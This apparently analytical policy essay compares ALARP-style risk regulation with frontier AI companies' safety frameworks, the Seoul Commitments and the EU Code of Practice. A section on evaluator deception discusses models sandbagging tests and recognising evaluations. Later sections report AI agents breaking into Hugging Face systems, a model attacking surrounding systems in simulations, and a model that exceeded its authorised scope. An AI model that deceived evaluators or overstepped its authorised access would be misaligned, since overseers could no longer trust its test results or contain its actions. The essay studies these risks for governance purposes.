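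A margin of safety makes the limit stricter to allow for errors in estimating risk, but unlike a middle region, it may require nothing more of a developer who is below that limit. Raman and colleagues do ask for more. They propose that small, detectable increases in capability should prompt a wider search for hazards, and that developers should invest adequately in alignment and mitigation before the increases become substantial. They would not count the small increases as intolerable, since that would punish developers for running sensitive tests.

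Raman and colleagues propose a duty to act on risks that are still below the line, which the Seoul Commitments lack. They also set a rough lower boundary at the point where tests first detect an increase. They want developers to prove that their models are safe, and governments to build the capacity to check these claims. Their proposal therefore has counterparts to four of the five features of the British framework. It lacks a rule for when to stop investing in mitigation, since it does not define how much is adequate.

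Their terms are not entirely consistent. In a footnote, they define a "critical" level of risk, which begins with any substantial increase and is distinctly lower than the intolerable level. Between the two levels, a regulator could, for instance, bar a model with a slight privacy risk from handling health records but allow other uses. But if the intolerable line is also at roughly the substantial level, the two levels nearly coincide and leave little room for such restrictions.

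### A worked case: deceiving the evaluators

One of the three case studies in Raman and colleagues' report, on models that deceive their evaluators, shows how hard it is to turn such a threshold into a test. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, so that its developer releases it without the right safeguards. Every threshold that relies on testing would then be unreliable. Raman and colleagues consider the risk intolerable if a model can deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently" about its capabilities or safety.

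They judged that no method of detecting deception directly was mature enough for high-stakes decisions. Researchers had caught a model reasoning deceptively on a hidden scratchpad, but a more powerful model might detect that someone could read the scratchpad. Methods that compare a model's statements with its internal representation of what is true were promising but unproven.

Raman and colleagues therefore chose a capability that a model would need to deceive evaluators, the ability to tell a test from real use. A model without it would be right about half the time, and they set the threshold at 60%. They propose that a developer whose model reaches this level should stop scaling it up and treat its other test results with suspicion, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned.

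Sampling error can make it unclear whether a model is below the 60% threshold. If a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, its score is below 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%. Elsewhere in their report, Raman and colleagues say that developers might compare either the average result or the upper end of the interval with the threshold. They add that an interval overlapping the threshold calls for a larger sample. With 550 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 52% to 58%, and the model would pass on either basis. Using the upper end puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to collect more evidence before treating the model as safe.

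Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could recognise every test and still answer at random, scoring 50% however capable it became. A larger sample would not solve this problem. They call the 60% figure preliminary and are much more confident in the threshold it stands in for. Just below the line, where a model scores between 50% and 60%, they expect the developer to test it frequently during training, but this part of the proposal does not require the developer to make the model less able to recognise tests.

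### Who has to show that enough has been done

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In all four, public authorities usually define acceptable risk, and companies must show that they meet the definition. Behrens and Özcan say that AI reverses this arrangement, because companies define acceptable risk themselves and government institutes test a model only if its developer voluntarily gives them access.

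Their account of British nuclear regulation comes closest to a middle region. Operators submit a safety case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation that sets out every potential hazard and shows that they have reduced the risks as far as ALARP requires. Numerical thresholds matter less than in the United States, and the regulator judges each site individually. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can withhold or revoke the site's licence until the operator adds safeguards and submits a new case.

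Behrens and Özcan expand ALARP as "As Low As Reasonably Possible", which makes it sound stricter than it is, because not everything possible is reasonably practicable. Their description of a mature framework also emphasizes testing for a fully defined condition and then taking a fully defined action, rather than ALARP. That would make company policies more precise, but a policy with a precise trigger can still require nothing of the developer below it.

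AI developers have adopted the safety case, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers have left out much of what makes it useful. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the work on frontier AI instead concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model and on evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

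Early in development, a developer has more ways to meet its duty to keep reducing risk. It can still, for example, change the training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. A safety case written just before release may show that the risk is below a threshold, but it will not show whether the developer ignored an easy way to make the model safer a year earlier. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks collected throughout development.

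### If the harm has no upper limit

ALARP developed around hazards such as mine collapses and chemical explosions, whose worst outcomes are terrible but finite. Some AI risks might include human extinction. If that harm counts as infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate. The developer could then never refuse a safeguard, and because abandoning the model is also a safeguard, the developer could never deploy it. The test would also fail to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, because halving the risk and reducing it by a trillionth would both have infinite benefit.

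Part of the reply is that assuming infinite severity also makes other methods unusable. Campos and colleagues prefer to express risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. If the severity is infinite, any probability above zero exceeds the tolerance. Anyone who wants to limit expected harm therefore has to assign the worst outcome a finite severity.

If the harm is given a finite value, however large, ALARP eventually lets the developer stop adding safeguards. Suppose the harm is the death of eight billion people, each valued at £2 million as in the earlier example, for a total of £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion is then worth £16 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to pay up to £160 million a year for it. If the safeguard lowered the chance by only one in a trillion, the limit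 would be £160,000 a year, so the developer could turn it down if it cost £1 million a year.

This reply's weakness is that the answer depends largely on the chosen value. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the judgements people disagree about. Counting a thousand times as many lives would raise both spending limits a thousandfold.

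Another reply is that the British framework never relied on ALARP alone, because HSE also rules out some extreme consequences, however unlikely. Raman and colleagues similarly treat intolerable risks as absolute. But if this approach were applied literally to extinction, it would forbid every model that had any chance of causing it. Behrens and Özcan observe that only a complete ban on advanced AI would reduce its risk to zero, and that a ban would also eliminate its benefits.

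In principle, a sloping limit like the Dutch one avoids a ban, because the permitted probability falls steeply as the death toll rises but never reaches zero. However, it was written for nuclear accidents and does not extend well to much larger death tolls. For eight billion deaths, the formula gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros), and no developer could demonstrate a risk that low. ALARP can't supply an upper limit on catastrophic risk, so somebody would have to openly choose one higher than the formula's, accepting some chance of catastrophe, before ALARP could govern the risks below it.

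### If the probability is a guess

Even with an agreed value for the harm, the result depends on how likely the harm is. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would cause £10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing £20 million a year would halve its probability. The table shows the result for starting probabilities that differ by up to a factor of 100.

| Yearly chance of the attack without the safeguard | Harm prevented per year | Cost divided by harm prevented | Must the developer adopt the safeguard? |
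|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50 million | 0.4 | Yes, even under plain proportionality |
| 0.1% | £5 million | 4 | Yes with a disproportion factor of 10, no with a factor of 3 |
| 0.01% | £0.5 million | 40 | No with either factor |

Uncertainty on this scale is realistic. Raman and colleagues mention an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is 23 times the lower one, and other experts heavily contested the assumptions behind both. There is even less past data on AI risks. Small errors also multiply. If an estimate is made by multiplying the probabilities of five steps in an attack, and each is 2.5 times too low, the result is almost 100 times too low.

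A company that has to pay for safeguards also has a reason to prefer the bottom row. Koessler and colleagues discuss the same temptation with risk thresholds. They suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates, or require separate assessors for each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to deliberately distort the final number, but separating the assessors doesn't help if they all share the same mistaken assumptions.

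A risk threshold is just as exposed to bad estimates. If the company's threshold were a 0.1% yearly chance of the attack, the same hundredfold range would run from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it. But after an underestimate, a company with only a threshold may do nothing further, whereas ALARP still requires it to adopt any safeguard cheap enough to pass at the lower estimate. At an estimate of 0.01% and a disproportion factor of 10, for example, the spending limit for a safeguard that halved the risk would be £5 million, so the company would have to buy one that cost £2 million.

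Regulators could also require developers to use the pessimistic end of the range, much as Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of a confidence interval with a threshold. In the example, the developer would start from 1% and would have to adopt the £20 million safeguard unless it produced evidence that the true probability was lower. But a sufficiently pessimistic guess could justify almost any expense, so someone would still have to decide which guesses to take seriously.

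A developer can sometimes compare safeguards without knowing the probability of harm. If two safeguards cost the same, and one would halve the risk while the other would reduce it by a tenth, the first is better whether the starting chance is 1% or 0.01%. The developer would still not know whether ALARP required it to buy either.

### If there is little good practice to follow

Most British employers avoid these calculations by following established good practice, but frontier AI has much less of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and were written for narrower systems. It also finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that emerging safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.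 Campos and colleagues noted that, by early 2025, researchers had not demonstrated for large language models any of the methods that might give strong assurance that a highly capable model is safe.

Other industries often built up their standards after accidents. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978 after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Developers cannot safely learn about global catastrophes this way. They can learn from smaller events, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm.

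There is also more good practice to draw on than it first appears. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates problems on which experts have no consensus from those where they largely agree and companies have failed to act. A regulator could treat the agreed measures as good practice immediately and reserve case-by-case argument for the rest. Some methods need no AI-specific consensus. Feakins and colleagues argue that established techniques for identifying hazards and structuring a safety argument apply to any technology. But someone independent has to decide which practices qualify, or the largest developers' habits could become the standard, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared in the European debate.

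### Vagueness and innovation

Koessler and colleagues summarise older criticisms that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because HSE has never fixed a disproportion factor. But the Seoul texts rely on "adequately" and "appropriate" without specifying what a developer should compare, whereas ALARP at least calls for weighing the cost of a particular safeguard against the harm it would prevent.

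Fixed rules would be clearer still, and some researchers have suggested turning the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is meant to let developers argue from the circumstances of a particular system, which a rigid rule would prevent. That flexibility is hard to supervise, but it works in British nuclear regulation because the regulator has the expertise to examine each case and the power to reject it. A company applying ALARP to itself would have the flexibility without the supervision, which would make the complaint of vagueness much harder to answer.

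ALARP is more permissive than a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", and it leaves developers free to innovate by finding a cheaper safeguard that works equally well. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds can encourage companies to invent better and less expensive ways of reducing risk.

The stronger evidence for this complaint comes from cases at the bottom of the risk scale, such as the reactor filters that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce criticised. A firm lower boundary would prevent much of this waste, but only if it were a fixed level of risk. Raman and colleagues imply a boundary at the smallest increase in capability that tests can detect. That boundary would move down as tests improved, so developers would have to act on ever smaller risks.

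## How the signatory companies drew and applied their lines, 2024 to 2026

Of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul Commitments, twelve have published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. This list comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study released in December 2025. The study also names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The two lists cover only 18 companies and omit Samsung, which signed in Seoul. Such omissions probably explain why *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight companies without a framework. A later version of the SaferAI study mentions a policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 and still counts twelve frameworks.

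The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, but xAI did not release its final version until August. SaferAI found that this version omitted the specific capability thresholds in the earlier draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The draft may not have bound the company, and the Commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. But a threshold is a weak upper limit if the company can delete it after its model has passed it.

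### What the lines consist of

The table compares five of the frameworks. Anthropic's is version 2.2, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The entries for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and those for the other four companies come from SaferAI's study.

| Company | What the line consists of | What must happen past it | What the company owes below it |
|---|---|---|---|
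| Anthropic | Capabilities, grouped into AI Safety Levels | Stronger safeguards, and a pause in training more capable models if the safeguards are not ready | A list of safeguards for ASL-2 models, and regular tests |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capabilities in three areas | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and during development at Critical | No graded duties |
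| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | A recommended grade of security, and deployment safeguards that the company "may" use | No lower tier for misuse |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes that a model would "uniquely enable" | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate levels", or an end to development if they fail | Nothing that defines "moderate" |
| G42 | Four capability levels | Detailed deployment safeguards at the first three levels, none yet at the fourth | Lighter safeguards at the lower levels |

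OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI connects both levels to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not specify how likely that harm would have to be. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

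The standard these safeguards have to meet is vague. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk sounds like the right standard for any dangerous capability, so it specifies almost nothing about this one. The Seoul Commitments had used a similarly vague phrase, "adequately mitigated".

Anthropic was more specific about ASL-3 models. Version 2.2 required that people with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help with a catastrophe beyond what other tools offered. It had no equivalent standard for ASL-4. According to SaferAI, Google DeepMind gave the fullest reasons for pairing particular capabilities with particular grades of security. But Google DeepMind never defined the "heightened risk of severe harm" that its capability levels stand for. It also declined to set criteria for accepting risk from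 misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, because it considered its capability levels for misalignment exploratory.

Meta and xAI started from harms instead. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the capabilities that would make them possible. This resembles the mapping that Koessler and colleagues recommend. xAI sets a severity figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but omits the likelihood needed for a risk threshold. Its response is also tentative, since it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". If benefits can justify a risk of any size, xAI has not drawn a line for intolerable risk in the British sense.

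### What companies owe below the line

OpenAI has moved away from a middle region since signing the Seoul commitments. The 2025 version of its framework drops the "low" and "medium" grades used in the 2023 version because they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. If a model crosses no threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action.

OpenAI has removed persuasion, the area it used in 2023 to illustrate a "medium" model, from the framework. It decided that the harms did not meet its definition of severe, and now handles them through its usage policies and the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms, so it may still work on a risk it has removed from the framework. However, it no longer applies the framework's procedure for judging whether safeguards against that risk are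 sufficient.

There are a few signs of a continuing duty. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It also expects to "continuously improve" its safeguards. But it plans to review whether they are sufficient when evidence suggests they are not working as expected. A British employer would also have to act when a safeguard was working well, if a reasonably cheap addition would make it work better.

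G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, comes closer to a graded duty, since it specifies safeguards at three successive levels. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and discloses this in its study. Anthropic's version 2.2 listed security measures for ASL-2 models in six categories, including suppliers, offices and staff, and required tests at fixed intervals of time and computing power. Both companies therefore promised a fair amount for models that were not yet very dangerous, but once they had put the listed measures in place, they had no obligation to consider what else would help.

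Meta's "moderate" is a different kind of lower tier. A company that must reduce a severe risk to a moderate one has to go further than one that only has to get back under the line. Meta did not define "moderate". If it had, it could still have had to reduce risks that fell between that level and the line. SaferAI gave Meta only 10% for its standard on deployment safeguards.

### The yellow zone in the Shanghai framework

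Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Neither had signed the Seoul Commitments. They offered the framework as a model for other developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and developers are to test for this with benchmarks of biological knowledge.

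*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should strengthen its protective measures and add oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the paper says, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release.

The yellow zone is therefore more than an early warning, and goes further than the Seoul Commitments, because a developer has to act on a risk while it is still below the unacceptable level. It is not an ALARP zone, however. The paper describes a duty to strengthen protection when a model nears the yellow line, so a developer could adopt one extra measure, obtain approval and proceed. For the zone to work like HSE's middle region, the framework would need a test for when the extra protection was enough.

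Chinese companies have made their own, less specific promises. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix problems in a "timely" way. The pledge to fix problems applies whether or not a model is near a threshold, though it again leaves open how much a company must do.

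### How the companies scored on defining a tolerance

SaferAI's researchers scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. One or two researchers made the first assessment and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

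Defining a risk tolerance was among the weakest areas.

| Company | Score for defining a risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 13% | 16% |
| Anthropic | Below 10% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | 20% |
| The other seven | Below 10% | 8% to 24% |

These low figures combine a moderate result with two very poor ones. Most companies described in words what they wanted to avoid, and SaferAI scored Meta's description at 75%, xAI's at 50% and Google DeepMind's at 10%. But none stated its tolerance as a combination of likelihood and severity, and almost none described how it had chosen the level or whom it had consulted. SaferAI also found that no company had shown that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its tolerance, which is the judgement that Paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments depends on.

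The scores measure documents, so a company with good safety practices but a sparse written framework would score badly. They also depend on the choice of criteria. The website AI Lab Watch, which used a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

The study's criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both works. Because that framework lets developers take on risk up to the tolerance, a company could score full marks for defining its tolerance without using cheap safeguards that would reduce risk further. The study is therefore good evidence that the companies' upper limits are poorly defined, but it was not designed to detect a middle region below them.

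No company scored above 50% on stopping. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50% for promising, with various qualifications, to halt if their safeguards proved insufficient. The other eight scored 25% or less.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It was a complete rewrite, built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

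The condition about a lead seems to reflect a concern that if a company pauses while its rivals are level with it, they will carry on, and the world will get similar models from developers who may be less careful. A company that is well ahead can pause for a while without losing its position. The argument is serious, especially for a company that believes its safeguards are better than the alternatives. But it makes the limit depend on the company's competitive position, even though the model is equally dangerous however far behind the nearest rival is.

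Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency. Version 3.0 extends the exception to ordinary commercial competition, which frontier developers normally face.

In paragraph IV, Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The clause on evolving approaches lets a company revise how it carries out that promise, but not discard it. If Anthropic's thresholds limit the total risk from its model, a policy of continuing past them because a rival is close conflicts with paragraph IV. The conflict disappears if its thresholds limit only the risk it adds to what competitors are already creating. The Commitments let a company base its thresholds on any relevant factor, so a signatory that defines them this way can give up the pause and arguably still comply with the text.

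Anthropic still chose to slow down after dropping the pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported in December that the company had decided to delay the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. A voluntary pause has some value, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

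### If rivals have already raised the risk

Version 3.0 extended the idea behind the marginal-risk clauses already in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. These clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. SaferAI quotes Anthropic's reasoning in version 2.2 that it might lower its requirements in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

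OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It gives little protection if the competitor has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then satisfy it.

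Meta's threshold depends on what other companies' models can do. Its promise to stop development applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so once a rival's model can do the same, Meta's arguably no longer qualifies. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to what tools available in 2021 could provide, so a competitor's later release doesn't change the baseline. A rival can affect how many safeguards OpenAI requires for such a model, but not whether the model counts as High.

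Suppose again that a company's threshold is a 1% yearly chance of a £1 billion attack, and that its safeguards keep the chance of an attack using its model at 0.2%. A rival then releases a similar model with weak safeguards. If the company relaxed its own safeguards, the chance of an attack using its model would rise to 2%. But most of those attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model, so the total chance of an attack would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

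Under a marginal-risk clause, the company could count only the 0.2 points and proceed. A British-style upper limit would stop it, because its own model would be at twice the threshold. HSE's limit for large accidents applies to each major industrial site separately, and the owner of a chemical works that exceeds it cannot justify this by pointing to a more dangerous works next door. Counting the risk from both sites together would not help the owner either, because the neighbours' total risk would be even further above the limit, which is a reason to reduce it.

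Small additions also accumulate. If ten companies each added 0.2 points on this reasoning, the total would rise by two points, even though each company considered its own addition insignificant. Each new release would also make the next one look less important. SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

Marginal risk arguably has a place in the British scheme, but only below the intolerable line, where ALARP applies. If the company's safeguards kept attackers away from its model and the attackers all gave up, the safeguards would prevent an expected £18 million of harm a year. If most attackers went to the rival, the safeguards would prevent only £2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most the company would have to spend would fall from £180 million a year to £20 million. The company could therefore forgo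 some very expensive safeguards because its rival was careless, but only while the risk from its own model stayed below the intolerable line.

### Astra and the Critical line

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments with the launch. Those commitments had become legally binding a month earlier, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to SaferAI's study.

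Unlike the Seoul Commitments, the law gives an outsider standing to disagree with a company. But it holds the company to the framework the company itself wrote, and a vaguer framework is harder to break. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. The older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

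Three months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, in Astra, a model still in development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI acted more selectively. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's latest models intended for release. It attributes the pause to the evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some Astra training and testing continued under new security rules, while many other tasks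 waited until they could meet those rules. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, made the designation official. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and that it could release the model. The release began two days later, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

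"Critical" therefore worked as a trigger for mitigation. It delayed Astra and made it more expensive, but OpenAI still released it with the same capabilities it had found to be Critical. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards made an otherwise intolerable model tolerable. HSE and paragraph IV both let an operator modify an activity until the risk falls, but it is difficult to check that the risk fell far enough.

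OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests that tried to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But OpenAI did not say in advance what failure rate would be low enough, and SaferAI had found no company that specified measurable limits of this kind.

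OpenAI had also not revised its framework as planned. In the 2025 text, it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. *Path to Astra* does require safeguards for a Critical model to robustly prevent malicious use and to detect and contain unauthorised actions quickly. These aims are sensible, but they would need more detail to serve as a standard that a model can meet or fail.

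Some of the safeguards resemble what ALARP would require. OpenAI restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with defenders to follow, and accepted that its monitoring would interrupt legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could affect work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also published an estimate that its expanded monitoring of internal training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With an estimate of the harm prevented, a critic could begin to ask whether the next safeguard was worth adding.

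However, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and it plans to adjust them after the release to reduce interruptions and widen access. A British employer may also drop a measure that turns out to be grossly disproportionate, but it could not count delays to other people as a cost when justifying that decision. Convenience for users is one of the main reasons OpenAI gives for its changes.

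Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI treated this risk as too high to accept, at least for the time being, because of how the model behaved rather than how capable it was. The firmest limit OpenAI applied in 2026 was therefore not one of its capability thresholds.

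### Proposals at the end of 2026

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to move its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a "north star" and said the company was writing a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections. This partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers concentrate on the decision to deploy. If the documentation recorded which safeguards the company had considered and rejected, it could also support something like ALARP.

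Around the beginning of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. This is an upper limit that benefits cannot override, and it is stated more plainly than anything in the Seoul Commitments. They want a cap on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a series of capability thresholds below it. The cap could rise as safety techniques improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

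Like the existing frameworks, the thresholds would require a demonstration from the developer at each step and nothing in particular between steps. Measuring them would also be hard. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are difficult to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the calculations rely on the company's internal code.

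Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. If every developer had to meet the same thresholds, marginal-risk clauses and Anthropic's condition about having a lead would lose most of their purpose. But the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

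## The EU Code of Practice and international statements, 2025 to 2026

The European Union gave a public authority a role in these decisions well before OpenAI made its proposal. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to those models' capabilities that significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed official text on when a developer may accept a risk from frontier AI.

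Independent experts led the drafting over nine months. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call it the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. At least one drafter, vice-chair Markus Anderljung, knew the British scheme well, having co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds that presented ALARP as one possible condition for accepting AI risks.

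### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

A company that signs the chapter commits to adopting a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories did. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Before releasing a model in Europe, the company identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process.

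As part of the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It may express these estimates in words, such as "moderate", or as ranges of percentages and euros. The Seoul Commitments let companies set thresholds without such estimates.

Commitment 4 governs how a company decides whether risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers may also take account of the model's tendencies or of risk estimates, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. For risks other than the four, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain how it uses the tiers or other criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable.

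The overall judgement matters because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If each of the four risks independently had a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 3.6% a year.

Suppose a developer sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lowest if it can exploit known software flaws, the next if it can find new ones, and the highest if it can attack a well-defended network without human help. If a new model can find new flaws but cannot carry out a whole attack, the highest tier satisfies the rule that at least one tier must be unreached. The framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and the developer must show that the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place. If a later model reached the highest tier, the developer would have to define another above it.

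When applying its criteria, the company must add a safety margin for three kinds of error. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, or users may find ways round the safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk.

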